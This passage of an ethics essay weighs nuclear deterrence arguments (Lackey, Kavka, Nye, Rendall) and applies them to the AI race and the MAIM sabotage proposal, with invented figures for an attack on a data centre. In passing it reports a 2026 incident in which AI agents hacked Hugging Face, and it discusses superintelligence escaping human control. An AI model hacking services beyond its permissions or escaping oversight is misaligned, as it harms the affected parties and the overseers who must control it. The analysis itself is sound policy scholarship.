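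Suppose the yearly risk that deterrence fails starts at 1 percent and halves every ten years. The total chance of a failure then never rises above about 18 percent. Nuclear war is inevitable only if the yearly risk doesn't keep falling towards zero. Rendall accepts that a low enough risk might give people time to solve the problem, but he doubts the risk can stay low for that long without radical changes in international relations.

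The arithmetic also raises a problem for Kavka's rule, which doesn't specify how far ahead to look. Suppose the risk of disaster is 1 percent a year with deterrence and 2 percent a year without it. Over fifty years, deterrence lowers the total risk from 64 percent to 39 percent, but over three hundred years the reduction is only from 99.8 percent to 95 percent. Someone who cares about the next three centuries gains little from deterrence's lower risk and has more reason to ask which disaster would be worse.

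### Why nobody knows the yearly risk

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. After thirteen days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president had put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later thought the risk of nuclear use might have been as high as one in a hundred. They were estimating slightly different things, but their estimates are still far apart for two men who sat in the same meetings. Neither knew at the time that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons for use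 against an invasion, or that, by some accounts, officers on a Soviet submarine had argued about whether to fire a nuclear torpedo at the American ships harassing it.

Supporters of deterrence can point out that Kennedy and Khrushchev both backed down in the Cuban missile crisis. In Diplomatic Courier's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine*, Nye notes that Kennedy had a far larger arsenal and still felt deterred by a small risk of escalation. He takes this as evidence that deterrence doesn't require a high probability of nuclear use. But the crisis was about nuclear missiles, so the weapons that made the two men cautious had also brought them close to war. Later near misses, such as the Soviet false alarm of 1983, are just as hard to interpret, because they show both that safeguards worked and that war could have followed if they had failed.

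We can't learn much about small risks from the long peace since 1945. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. If the yearly risk of nuclear war had been 5 percent since then, the chance of going 77 years without one would have been about 2 percent, so a risk that high is hard to believe. At 1 percent a year the chance would have been 46 percent, and at 0.1 percent it would have been 93 percent. The peace was therefore only about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1 percent as at 1 percent, although the two rates imply very different futures.

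It is also unclear how much nuclear weapons have contributed to the peace between great powers since 1945. Rendall writes that great power wars have averaged about two a century in the modern era, and cites research suggesting that their absence since 1945 could be chance. At the old rate, a gap of eighty years would occur by chance about one time in five. A writer for the blog Arms Control Wonk (2021) thinks that the non-use of nuclear weapons "didn't happen by chance", but gives diplomacy part of the credit and calls deterrence "exceedingly dangerous".

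Nuclear weapons also don't prevent every attack on their owners. Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* describes how Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used drones smuggled into Russia to attack the bases of its nuclear bombers in June 2025. By Ukraine's count, the drones destroyed at least ten bombers. The attack weakens broader claims about the protection that nuclear weapons give, but it doesn't refute the claim that deterrence prevents nuclear war, which is the benefit that matters most in Lackey's calculation.

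### People who never agreed to the risk

Lackey also had an objection that doesn't depend on adding up lives. In 1985 he counted five states that practised nuclear deterrence (China, the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France), with about 1.6 billion of the world's 4.9 billion people. These states imposed a risk of fallout and nuclear winter on the other two-thirds, whom they did not govern.

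People impose risks on each other all the time, so Lackey needed to explain why the risk that nuclear deterrence imposes on countries without nuclear weapons is unfair. He drew on the legal scholar George Fletcher, who had argued that imposing a risk is fair when it is reciprocal. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each gains from the same freedom to drive. Countries without nuclear weapons can't endanger the nuclear powers in return, and the nuclear powers try hard to stop them from gaining that ability.

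A defender of deterrence might reply that drivers also kill pedestrians who never agreed to anything. Lackey answered that if drivers kill 20,000 people a year in the United States, and a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside it, one nuclear winter would kill as many people as 10,000 years of driving. Deterrence would be no worse than driving only if such catastrophes were at least about 10,000 years apart, and Lackey thought nobody could honestly believe they would be. Kavka draws a distinction that also weakens the analogy. Someone who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger deliberately takes the risk of killing someone by accident, whereas someone who joins a violent gang risks later killing on purpose. Deterrence is more like joining the gang, because if it fails, someone may give the order to fire.

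Another reply is that a risk of death is less serious than a death. Lackey imagined a dictator who offers a hundred people a choice. He will either draw one name from a hat and execute that person, or draw a number from 1 to 100 and execute everyone if it is 54. Each person faces a 1 percent chance of dying either way, and so has little reason to prefer one option. If choosing a victim by lot is a grave wrong, it's hard to see why the second scheme would be minor.

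Some defenders argue that deterrence benefits other countries by keeping the peace. Lackey replied that even America's allies did not seem to feel protected. Britain and France had built their own nuclear forces, and opposition to American cruise missiles was growing in Belgium and the Netherlands. This evidence shows that many Europeans had doubts, but their elected governments had chosen to stay in the alliance, which is some evidence of consent. Lackey's objection is much stronger for neutral countries, which had not joined any alliance.

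The hardest reply for Lackey to answer is that disarmament would also have exposed people to a danger they had not chosen. If the Soviet Union had gone on to dominate Western Europe, its new subjects would not have consented to that either. Lackey's defence relies on the distinction between killing people and failing to save them, which he considered essential to any morality of duties. Someone who accepts it can say that America would be responsible for its own missiles but not in the same way for Soviet tanks. Utilitarians reject the distinction, so the complaint about consent brings them back to weighing the benefits of deterrence against its risks.

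Rendall (2021), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, extends the objection to future generations, who would be the largest group of victims in a major nuclear war. They can't vote, protest or threaten anyone, and he concludes that continuing to rely on large arsenals is indefensible. This is narrower than Lackey's conclusion because it doesn't rule out an arsenal too small to cause a nuclear winter.

### Nye's five maxims

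Between Lackey's disarmament and an unconditional defence of deterrence, the most influential position is the one Nye set out in *Nuclear Ethics* (1986). He accepted deterrence on five conditions, which he called maxims:

1. Self-defence is a just but limited cause.
2. Never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons.
3. Minimise harm to innocent people.
4. Reduce the risks of nuclear war in the near term.
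5. Reduce reliance on nuclear weapons over time.

Nye derived the maxims from the just war tradition. The first concerns motives, the next two means and the last two consequences. In *Five conditions for a just nuclear deterrent*, published in The Christian Science Monitor, Nye wrote about the first that a state may defend its freedoms and culture as well as its survival, but that a crusade to rid the world of communism would be far too risky.

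Nye's position depends on what he called the usability paradox. Weapons that nobody could ever use would not deter, and weapons that are too easy to use might start the war they are meant to prevent. A government therefore has to accept some risk, and Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, says that the moral task is to find the best way of lowering it. This gives him grounds to reject policies such as letting battlefield commanders launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, which might strengthen deterrence but also makes a war by mistake more likely.

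The maxims can conflict. A small, accurate weapon would probably kill fewer innocent people than a large one, as the third maxim requires. But Nye worried that such weapons seem so usable that people have come to treat them as normal, which the second maxim forbids. He put reducing the risk of war ahead of changing what the weapons target, partly because some military targets are near cities. That ranking is sensible, but it depends on his judgment about odds that nobody knows.

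Those who believe the threat itself is wrong think no conditions can justify it. Other critics share Nye's concern with consequences but think he is too patient. Joan Rohlfing, a former president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, acknowledges a debt to Nye. But in *The Myth of "Just" Nuclear Deterrence*, Rohlfing (2023) calls for a new strategy because nuclear weapons could do existential harm to humanity. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, argues that the threat of nuclear war is already an emergency for the whole human race, and that the liberal international order has prioritised maintaining the nuclear order.

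Rendall objects to Nye's claim that deterrence can protect values such as freedom as well as lives. If the Soviet Union had conquered the United States, he argues, communist rule might have lasted a few decades, while the damage from a large nuclear war could have been permanent. He compares taking that risk to Athens and Sparta endangering much of the planet over their own quarrel. The Soviet example relies partly on hindsight, since nobody in 1962 knew that the Soviet Union would collapse in 1991. But his point about duration still holds, because even a tyranny that lasted two centuries would leave descendants who could recover from it.

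Nye accepted deterrence only on certain conditions, and governments may not be meeting his fifth maxim, which is to reduce their reliance on nuclear weapons. GIS Reports' *Nuclear deterrence after arms control collapse* records that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Nye regarded abolition as a worthy long-term goal but thought it unlikely in the short term among the nine states that now have nuclear weapons. If governments never reduce their reliance on these weapons, his position is hard to distinguish in practice from an unconditional defence of deterrence.

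### Why success breeds complacency

Rendall has tried to explain why this keeps happening. People judge a danger by how easily they can picture it, and few people alive today remember Hiroshima. Years without a disaster also make existing practice look safe. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA officials had grown more relaxed about small flaws in its design because so many flights had succeeded. But the calculation about the long peace shows that several decades without a nuclear war are almost as likely under a worrying level of risk as under a low one.

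In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), published in the European Journal of International Relations, Rendall argues that complacency only partly explains why states have not given up nuclear weapons. In *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he writes that people in the 1940s disagreed about how dangerous the bomb was. Leading scientists called for international control of atomic energy, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their security around the weapons, which made them hard to give up.

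Each generation since then has had a reason to keep relying on deterrence, because it enjoys whatever peace deterrence brings, and if war comes later, most of the cost will fall on its descendants. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, a president who serves four years has about a 0.4 percent chance of seeing deterrence fail. Reforming the international system would be difficult and unpopular, and the benefit would probably go to someone else. Each later president faces the same choice with the same odds until the war happens.

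Rendall doesn't claim that voters make this calculation. In 2018, Americans in two online surveys put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at close to 50 percent. Yet in mid-2022, months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Americans named inflation as the country's most serious problem by a wide margin. Research from the 1980s suggests that people saw nuclear war as far in the future and beyond their control.

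Rendall's argument explains why governments might keep a bad policy, but it doesn't prove that the policy is bad. Whether it is bad depends on the yearly risk and on whether anything safer is available. Rendall thinks disarmament could work under an international government with the power to enforce it, but that states don't want one because they value their sovereignty more. In the meantime, he recommends forms of deterrence that would limit the risk and extent of a nuclear winter, and more research into how rival states stop expecting war with each other.

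## Which differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter morally?

People who build AI often compare it to the atomic bomb. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has held up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as an example for governing AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued for something similar. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Their authors readily admit that the two technologies differ. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it supplies a vocabulary for discussing deterrence, and partly because we can also learn from seeing which nuclear policies wouldn't work for AI.

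Critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons object to it for nearly opposite reasons. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that the comparison makes AI look too much like a weapon, when AI is a general-purpose technology whose value rises gradually as it improves. The Lowy Institute's *The Nuclear Fallacy* (January 2026) argues that talk of a second Cold War makes the AI race look safer than it is.

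A moral argument about nuclear weapons applies to AI only if the facts it relies on are also true of AI. Several arguments about deterrence meet this condition, and some are stronger when applied to AI.

### Civilian benefits

Giving up AI, unlike scrapping warheads, would deprive hospitals of a useful technology. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Eoin McNamara (2024) expects advanced AI to improve medical treatment and green technology. He thinks it could also help the poorest regions because much of it is easy to copy. Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, but Horowitz and Kahn note that it supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.

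These benefits weaken the case for abstaining. Someone who wants to stop AI has to count the cures that would be lost. Lackey didn't have to do that when he argued that the United States should give up its nuclear weapons, though he did have to weigh the danger of a Soviet attack. Less would be lost if a ban on AI covered only the most powerful new systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the AI Snake Oil essay *AGI is not a milestone* that the economic gains from AI will arrive over decades, as people learn to use it. If they are right, delaying those systems by a year or two would do little harm. Anyone who expects superintelligence to cure cancer soon after it arrives will think a delay much more harmful.

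AI's benefits also matter to Lackey's objection that the nuclear powers endangered people without their consent. He thought driving was fair because the people it endangers also gain from it. A patient in Kenya may gain from a drug discovered with American AI, whereas American missiles helped her only if deterrence kept the peace. That makes it easier to defend exposing her to AI's ordinary risks, but the chance of a new drug doesn't mean she has consented to a risk of extinction.

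An attack on a data centre is harder to justify under the rules of just war than an attack on a missile silo. A silo has one purpose, but a data centre may run a military model and store a hospital's records at the same time. Anyone who attacks it has to justify the harm to the patients.

### Private companies

Deterrence theorists usually imagine a president who makes the threat and would give the order to carry it out. Governments guard nuclear weapons closely, whereas AI companies often sell their systems to customers who have nothing to do with war.

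A company can't easily use Walzer's argument from supreme emergency, which concerned the survival of a political community. A firm that skips safety tests to release a model before its competitor is protecting its market share. A government could claim that the firm's work is essential to national survival, but it would have to defend that claim and answer for the risks. Eoin McNamara points out that the experts who advise on AI safety are closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists in government programmes were, which gives governments a reason to seek advice from people with no stake in the industry.

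Private development also makes it harder to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Walzer thought that an army may attack workers who make what soldiers need to fight, such as tanks, while they are in the factory, but not workers who make what soldiers need to live, such as food. An engineer who improves a general-purpose model contributes a little to both, and to much that has nothing to do with soldiers. This strengthens the objection to assassinating researchers, a tactic some strategists list among the ways a state might slow a rival's AI.

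Companies may make the race less secretive because they need to advertise their products. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect breakthroughs to stay fairly visible for this reason. They contributed to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. But American companies already keep their strongest models in-house for a while.

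### Counting and inspection

Nye and the American bishops accepted deterrence only if states worked to reduce their reliance on it. Both positions assume that rivals can agree to cut their forces and check that the other side has done so.

Vaynman and Volpe think that AI fails this test. Inspectors in a nuclear power plant learn little about the country's tanks and aircraft. To check what an AI model is for, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how an army uses it, which are the secrets a rival would most like to have. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control, because an inspection thorough enough to be useful would reveal more than either side could accept. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on distinct hardware.

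Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, is more hopeful. A chip can perform only so many calculations per second, so if inspectors know where the advanced chips are, they can ask each owner to account for how they use them. The aim is to leave too little "dark compute", computing power with no known use, to hide a dangerous project. Horowitz and Kahn reply that smugglers have already moved large numbers of advanced chips into China, and that better algorithms need fewer chips. Counting chips therefore seems less effective than counting missiles, but much better than nothing.

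If promises of restraint remain this hard to check, states have less reason to trust them, and people who accept an AI arms race only under certain conditions may end up accepting it unconditionally. One power can still act first. Eoin McNamara recommends graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, a Cold War idea in which one power makes a voluntary concession and keeps inviting the others to match it. He thinks the European Union is the most likely to try this, because it cares less about military advantage than the United States and China do, and is behind them anyway.

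### No clear threshold

American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and even then some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the result. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, there is no comparable way to detect superintelligence. Even the people who build a superintelligent system may not know for some time that they have done so.

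Narayanan and Kapoor call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI. The Manhattan Project had an observable goal, because a bomb either explodes or doesn't. They think no particular level of AI ability has special significance. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some well-known commentators called it AGI, while others saw a modest improvement. Horowitz and Kahn add that even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas an old AI model does not.

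AI's lack of a visible threshold undermines threats, because a government that can't tell which project will provoke its rival doesn't know what to avoid. It also weakens the appeal to emergency, since a frightened government can always claim that disaster is imminent.

States could draw an arbitrary line, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model. Speed limits are also arbitrary, since nothing special happens to a car at 50 kilometres per hour, but drivers know the rule and can obey it. States would need to revise the limit regularly, because a more efficient method might produce the same dangerous system while staying under the limit.

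### Harm without a decision to use it

A nuclear weapon in a silo does nothing until someone launches it or makes a mistake. Developing nuclear weapons did cause harm, including through fallout from American tests in the Marshall Islands, but the worst catastrophe required a war. A superintelligence that escaped control could cause a catastrophe even if everyone involved wanted peace. According to the Modern War Institute essay, nuclear security is about controlling people, while AI safety is also about controlling an intelligent system.

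The wrongful intentions principle hardly applies to developers of superintelligence, because they don't intend the harm, even conditionally. Kavka's paradoxes therefore don't arise. The charge against the developers is recklessness, which raises Lackey's objection about imposing risk on people who never agreed to it. That objection is stronger here than in the nuclear case. A defender of deterrence could at least say that the weapons would probably never be used, but a developer of superintelligence intends to switch it on. Developers also can't avoid the objection by bluffing, because the risk comes from building and running the system.

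Lackey's argument for disarmament is much weaker when applied to AI. If one side disarms, a two-sided nuclear war becomes impossible, but one careless developer is enough to lose control of an AI. Suppose two countries are building superintelligence, and each project has an independent 10 percent chance of escaping control. The chance that at least one escapes is 19 percent. If one country stops, the risk falls to 10 percent. That is a large benefit, but the country that stopped is still in danger and now has less influence over the outcome. These figures are invented, and they leave out the effect of racing on each project's safety.

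Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI is so dangerous. They distinguish between capability, what a system can do, and power, what people allow it to do. They expect companies to insist on oversight because unsupervised AI is bad for business. They are probably right about many products, but the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face is evidence that a leading company can misjudge how much power it has given a system.

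### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

The Lowy Institute essay credits the Cold War's stability to each side's ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. It argues that AGI would remove this protection. The first state to have it could sabotage the rival's project, keep improving its own system at machine speed and lock the rival out of its own networks. Each government would therefore rather deploy an unsafe system than accept defeat. The essay calls this the "suicide region", in which both sides know that the technology may ruin them but fear defeat more.

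James Fearon, a contributor to the Kreps and colleagues collection, thinks that AI is unlikely to cancel nuclear deterrence. To do so, AI would have to allow either a first strike that destroys every enemy weapon or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same moment, through thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse in realistic conditions. If an attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 enemy weapons, it would have about a 13 percent chance of destroying them all, and on average two would survive.

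A cyberattack on the enemy's command system might disable every weapon at once, so the chances of disabling each one would no longer be independent. Fearon answers that states can isolate these systems from outside networks more rigorously than they do now, and that the damage would probably be temporary. Missile defence wouldn't stop a warhead delivered by other means. If smugglers can bring in huge quantities of drugs, a desperate government could smuggle in a small nuclear device.

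Fearon concludes that even an enormous lead in AI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear power. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, yet its weapons make it very dangerous to invade. On this view, a rival's lead in AI does not threaten national survival in a way that could justify desperate measures.

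The Modern War Institute essay reaches a similar conclusion. AI might detect submarines from tiny changes in water temperature, but it could also direct underwater drones that imitate submarines, so concealment may improve as fast as detection. This could leave governments chronically uncertain, which might lead them to build more weapons or make them more reluctant to strike.

Fearon's argument is stronger. The Lowy Institute's author doesn't explain how locking a country out of its networks would disarm a submarine already at sea. But countermeasures take time to build, and Fearon accepts that trying to restore a weakened deterrent could itself be dangerous. He also has no settled view on AI systems that pursue their own goals. He worries more about AI helping small groups make biological weapons than about a war between great powers.

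Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack to protect a deterrent that was never in danger. Kavka's exception would not cover that government, because its beliefs are mistaken. Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for it, but this is hard when companies raise money by making exaggerated claims.

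A lead in AI might also be short. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and Soviet spies helped to end it. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI knowledge spreads faster, because hundreds of thousands of specialists work in private companies that can't keep secrets on that scale. If a lead would be short, gaining it is a poor reason to accept a large risk.

A decisive lead would be a better reason to race if anyone could be trusted with it. Fearon argues that if AI could confer godlike powers, racing to get them would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be strong enough to control even one's own government. The moral case for racing therefore needs a lead that is large and lasting, but held by a government that can be trusted with it.

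### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Political scientists call the widespread feeling that using one would be abhorrent the *nuclear taboo*. The taboo grew gradually. In 1955 President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets, as one would use a bullet, and few presidents since would have said the same in public. Eoin McNamara uses the term more broadly, to include the stigma on governments that seek nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The recognised nuclear powers promised under the treaty, which came into force in 1970, to disarm eventually, and the other members promised not to build nuclear weapons.

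Unlike threats, the nuclear taboo restrains a government even when nobody could retaliate. It also supports Nye's second maxim, never to treat nuclear weapons as normal. Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave people a shared picture of what the taboo forbids. Several authors Hatz reviewed note that AI has produced no comparable consensus. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that even a very powerful AI might not have a visible effect overnight.

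Complacency is a greater danger with AI than it was with nuclear weapons, because a disaster that has never happened is even harder to picture than Hiroshima. That doesn't justify governments in waiting for an AI disaster to convince them of the danger, since a small one might not be convincing and a large one might be irreversible.

A taboo on a weapon can form without a catastrophe. In 1995 governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before they became ordinary weapons of war. But few people wanted those lasers for anything else, whereas millions use AI every day, so a taboo on AI as a whole is neither likely nor desirable. McNamara suggests starting with narrow military uses, such as autonomous weapons and targeted killing, though in January 2024 he thought even that unlikely for the time being. He also warns that stigma works less well on technology that is easy to copy, since a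 single government or company that doesn't share the stigma can spread the technology to the rest.

### The differences side by side

| Feature | Nuclear case | AI case | Moral consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian benefits | Modest, mostly electricity | Large and widespread | Weakens the case for abstaining; strengthens the case against attacks |
| Who builds it | Governments | Mostly private companies | Weakens appeals to national emergency; blurs who is a civilian |
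| Counting | Inspectors can count missiles | Inspectors can track chips, but not easily what they do | Makes promises of restraint harder to trust |
| Threshold | A test explosion | No agreed sign | Weakens threats and claims that danger is imminent |
| Source of harm | Mainly a decision to launch | Possibly development itself | Leaves the puzzle about intentions behind; strengthens the complaint about consent |
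| Lead | Brief monopoly, then stalemate | Decisive, or soon lost | Justifies large risks only if the lead lasts and its holder is trustworthy |
| Taboo | Grew after Hiroshima | None yet | Leaves restraint more dependent on rules and threats |

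## May a state threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project?

Compared with nuclear deterrence, which rests on a threat to kill millions of people, a threat to wreck computers looks much easier to defend. The best-known proposal for deterrence in AI begins with such a threat. It appeared in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. The paper calls its proposal *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, to recall mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, rival states threaten to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance.

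### How MAIM is meant to work

A state that alone had superintelligence might soon gain a decisive strategic advantage, with weapons nobody else could match, and its rivals could not rely on a promise not to misuse them. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. They therefore have a motive to stop the project whether or not they expect the state to keep control, and Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals will try to disable it before it is finished.

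The possible responses form an escalation ladder. A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, and could then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The early steps give the rival a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, because leading AI projects are easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, add that the largest data centres are hard to put underground and that security at most AI laboratories is "remarkably lax". This shows that states could sabotage each other's projects, but there is much less evidence that they are threatening to. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, thinks neither Washington nor Beijing sees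 the competition in these terms so far. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves made a weaker claim in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they expected MAIM to "become the default regime".

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney's review of the debate, separates the prediction that states will sabotage rivals' AI projects from the recommendation that they should. A correct prediction of sabotage would not make sabotage right. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. But the TIME article also urges the United States to make clear that a rival's destabilising project "will provoke retaliation", and a government that says this must either be ready to attack or be bluffing.

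The proposal includes measures to make the situation less dangerous. Governments would explain which activities would provoke which responses, keep talking about where the limits lie, and accept inspections of their data centres. They would also avoid fortifying those data centres too heavily, which follows from the security dilemma. Like a missile shield, a fortified data centre takes away the means a rival hoped to use to protect itself, so the rival might attack before the work is complete. Hendrycks and Khoja want the arrangement to hold for some years, until states can replace it with one that relies more on verification.

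MAIM is less like mutual assured destruction than its name suggests. Kavka's president would be retaliating after an attack, when striking back could no longer save anyone. Sabotage under MAIM would come before any attack and could still prevent the harm. That makes the threat easier to believe, but the state that carries it out would be the first to use force. Mazarr says MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", because the Cold War stayed cold when neither side could gain by striking first.

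### Who is the aggressor?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, criticised the proposal soon after it appeared. They called a threat to sabotage another country's AI development "unilateral and coercive" and feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side would watch the other with near paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the bid for total dominance is the unilateral and coercive act, and that the threat of sabotage preserves a balance of power. They add that many of the dangers the critics list, such as attacks based on poor intelligence, would arise in a race to superintelligence even without MAIM.

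Threatening sabotage is coercive, since its purpose is to make a rival stop, but coercion can be legitimate, as it often is when police use it. The disagreement is about whether building superintelligence wrongs other states badly enough to justify coercing the builder. Just war theory normally reserves "aggression" for attacks on another state's territory or independence, and training a model is not an attack. If acquiring a technology that could make a country dominant were aggression, Britain would have committed it by industrialising first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms adapt to strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right that opinion will change, but that wouldn't show that the new opinion is correct.

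A state has a better case for threatening sabotage when the danger is loss of control. A rival that takes a large risk of releasing an uncontrollable system endangers everyone, including its allies, however peaceful its aims. Similarly, a man who stores explosives in a block of flats hasn't attacked his neighbours, but they may take the explosives away if he won't listen to them. To have standing to object, though, a state that threatens sabotage on these grounds must accept the same limits on its own laboratories. Mazarr notes that *Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence with a plan for keeping America competitive in AI. The two are compatible only if American companies also avoid the kinds of projects that the United States threatens to attack.

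### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

A *pre-emptive* attack is meant to stop an imminent assault, while a *preventive* attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. Just war theorists generally allow some pre-emptive attacks and condemn nearly all preventive ones, because a danger that is years away may never arrive and leaves time for other remedies. Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force in June 1967 is the standard example of pre-emption, since Egypt had expelled United Nations peacekeepers and massed troops in the Sinai. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, and the UN Security Council condemned it unanimously.

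Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as "preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual definitions, both are preventive. When American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had enriched uranium well beyond what power stations need, but American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a bomb. The original MAIM paper used the more accurate phrase "preventive sabotage".

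Walzer, who defended Israel's attack in 1967, thought a state could strike before an attack was imminent if its rival clearly intended harm, was actively preparing to do it, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. AI fits the third condition rather well. If a rival could gain permanent dominance within months, a government that waited for proof might lose its chance to resist. The other two conditions are harder to satisfy, because the companies that train leading models mostly say they want to sell services and speed up science, and a model trained for those purposes looks much like one trained for war.

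Hendrycks and Khoja therefore have to justify sabotage by what a rival could do rather than what it intends. They say Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American promises that a superintelligence was for peaceful use. Russia might well be right to be sceptical, but a rule that allows attacks on states for what they could do has no obvious limit, since any country that grows faster than its neighbours will eventually be able to harm them. Walzer rejected wars to preserve the balance of power for this reason.

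The United States once faced a similar choice about China. In 1963 and 1964, officials under Kennedy and Johnson discussed destroying China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb, but Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and has never used one in war. The officials' fears were sincere, but an attack based on them would have killed people to prevent a nuclear attack that hasn't happened. This doesn't prove that waiting is always safe, and a superintelligence might be far more dangerous than China's first few bombs.

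*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper by Zachary Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that make such attacks more tempting. In the final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they compare three scenarios and find that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack in order to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This complicates the defence of MAIM as self-protection, which assumes a weaker state trying to avoid subjugation. The more likely attacker would already have the lead and be trying to stop others from catching up. If norms shifted to accept sabotage, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope, that state could also use them to justify an attack.

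The likelihood of a preventive attack depends partly on what leaders believe. In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, reads Burdette and Demelash's work as showing that AI makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He sees a dilemma, because governments need to understand the technology but may become more dangerous once they do. MAIM makes this dilemma worse, since a rival that doubts superintelligence is possible won't threaten anyone over it. Delaney therefore lists raising Chinese concern about the dangers of racing among the steps that supporters of MAIM might favour. Anyone trying to raise that concern should warn about loss of control and play down the prospect of world domination, which is more likely to tempt a government than to restrain it.

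### A data centre that also serves hospitals

Suppose country A fears an AI system that a company in country B is training. A's intelligence agencies think the system will soon be able to design its own successors. The company trains it in a large data centre that also holds the medical records and test results of forty hospitals. A has told B that A will act if training continues, B has refused to stop, and A's planners now have three options. The figures are invented.

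| Option | Delay to the project | Deaths among staff | Deaths among patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the training and nothing else | 1 month | 0 | 0 |
| Shut down the whole site | 3 months | 0 | 40 |
| Destroy the site | 12 months | 150 | 250 |

The principle of discrimination forbids attacks on civilians, so A first has to ask whether the data centre is a military target. If B's army depends on it, it may be one, even though it also serves hospitals. If the company is building a general-purpose model that A only expects the army to use one day, the data centre is much closer to a civilian building. The engineers inside are civilians in either case, although they are more closely involved in the disputed work than the hospitals' patients are.

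In relation to the patients, A is like the owner of Dworkin's imaginary bounce-back device, whose plan didn't depend on having civilians nearby. If the hospitals moved their records elsewhere, A's planners would be relieved and their plan would work just as well. The patients' deaths would therefore be a side effect, which just war theory sometimes permits.

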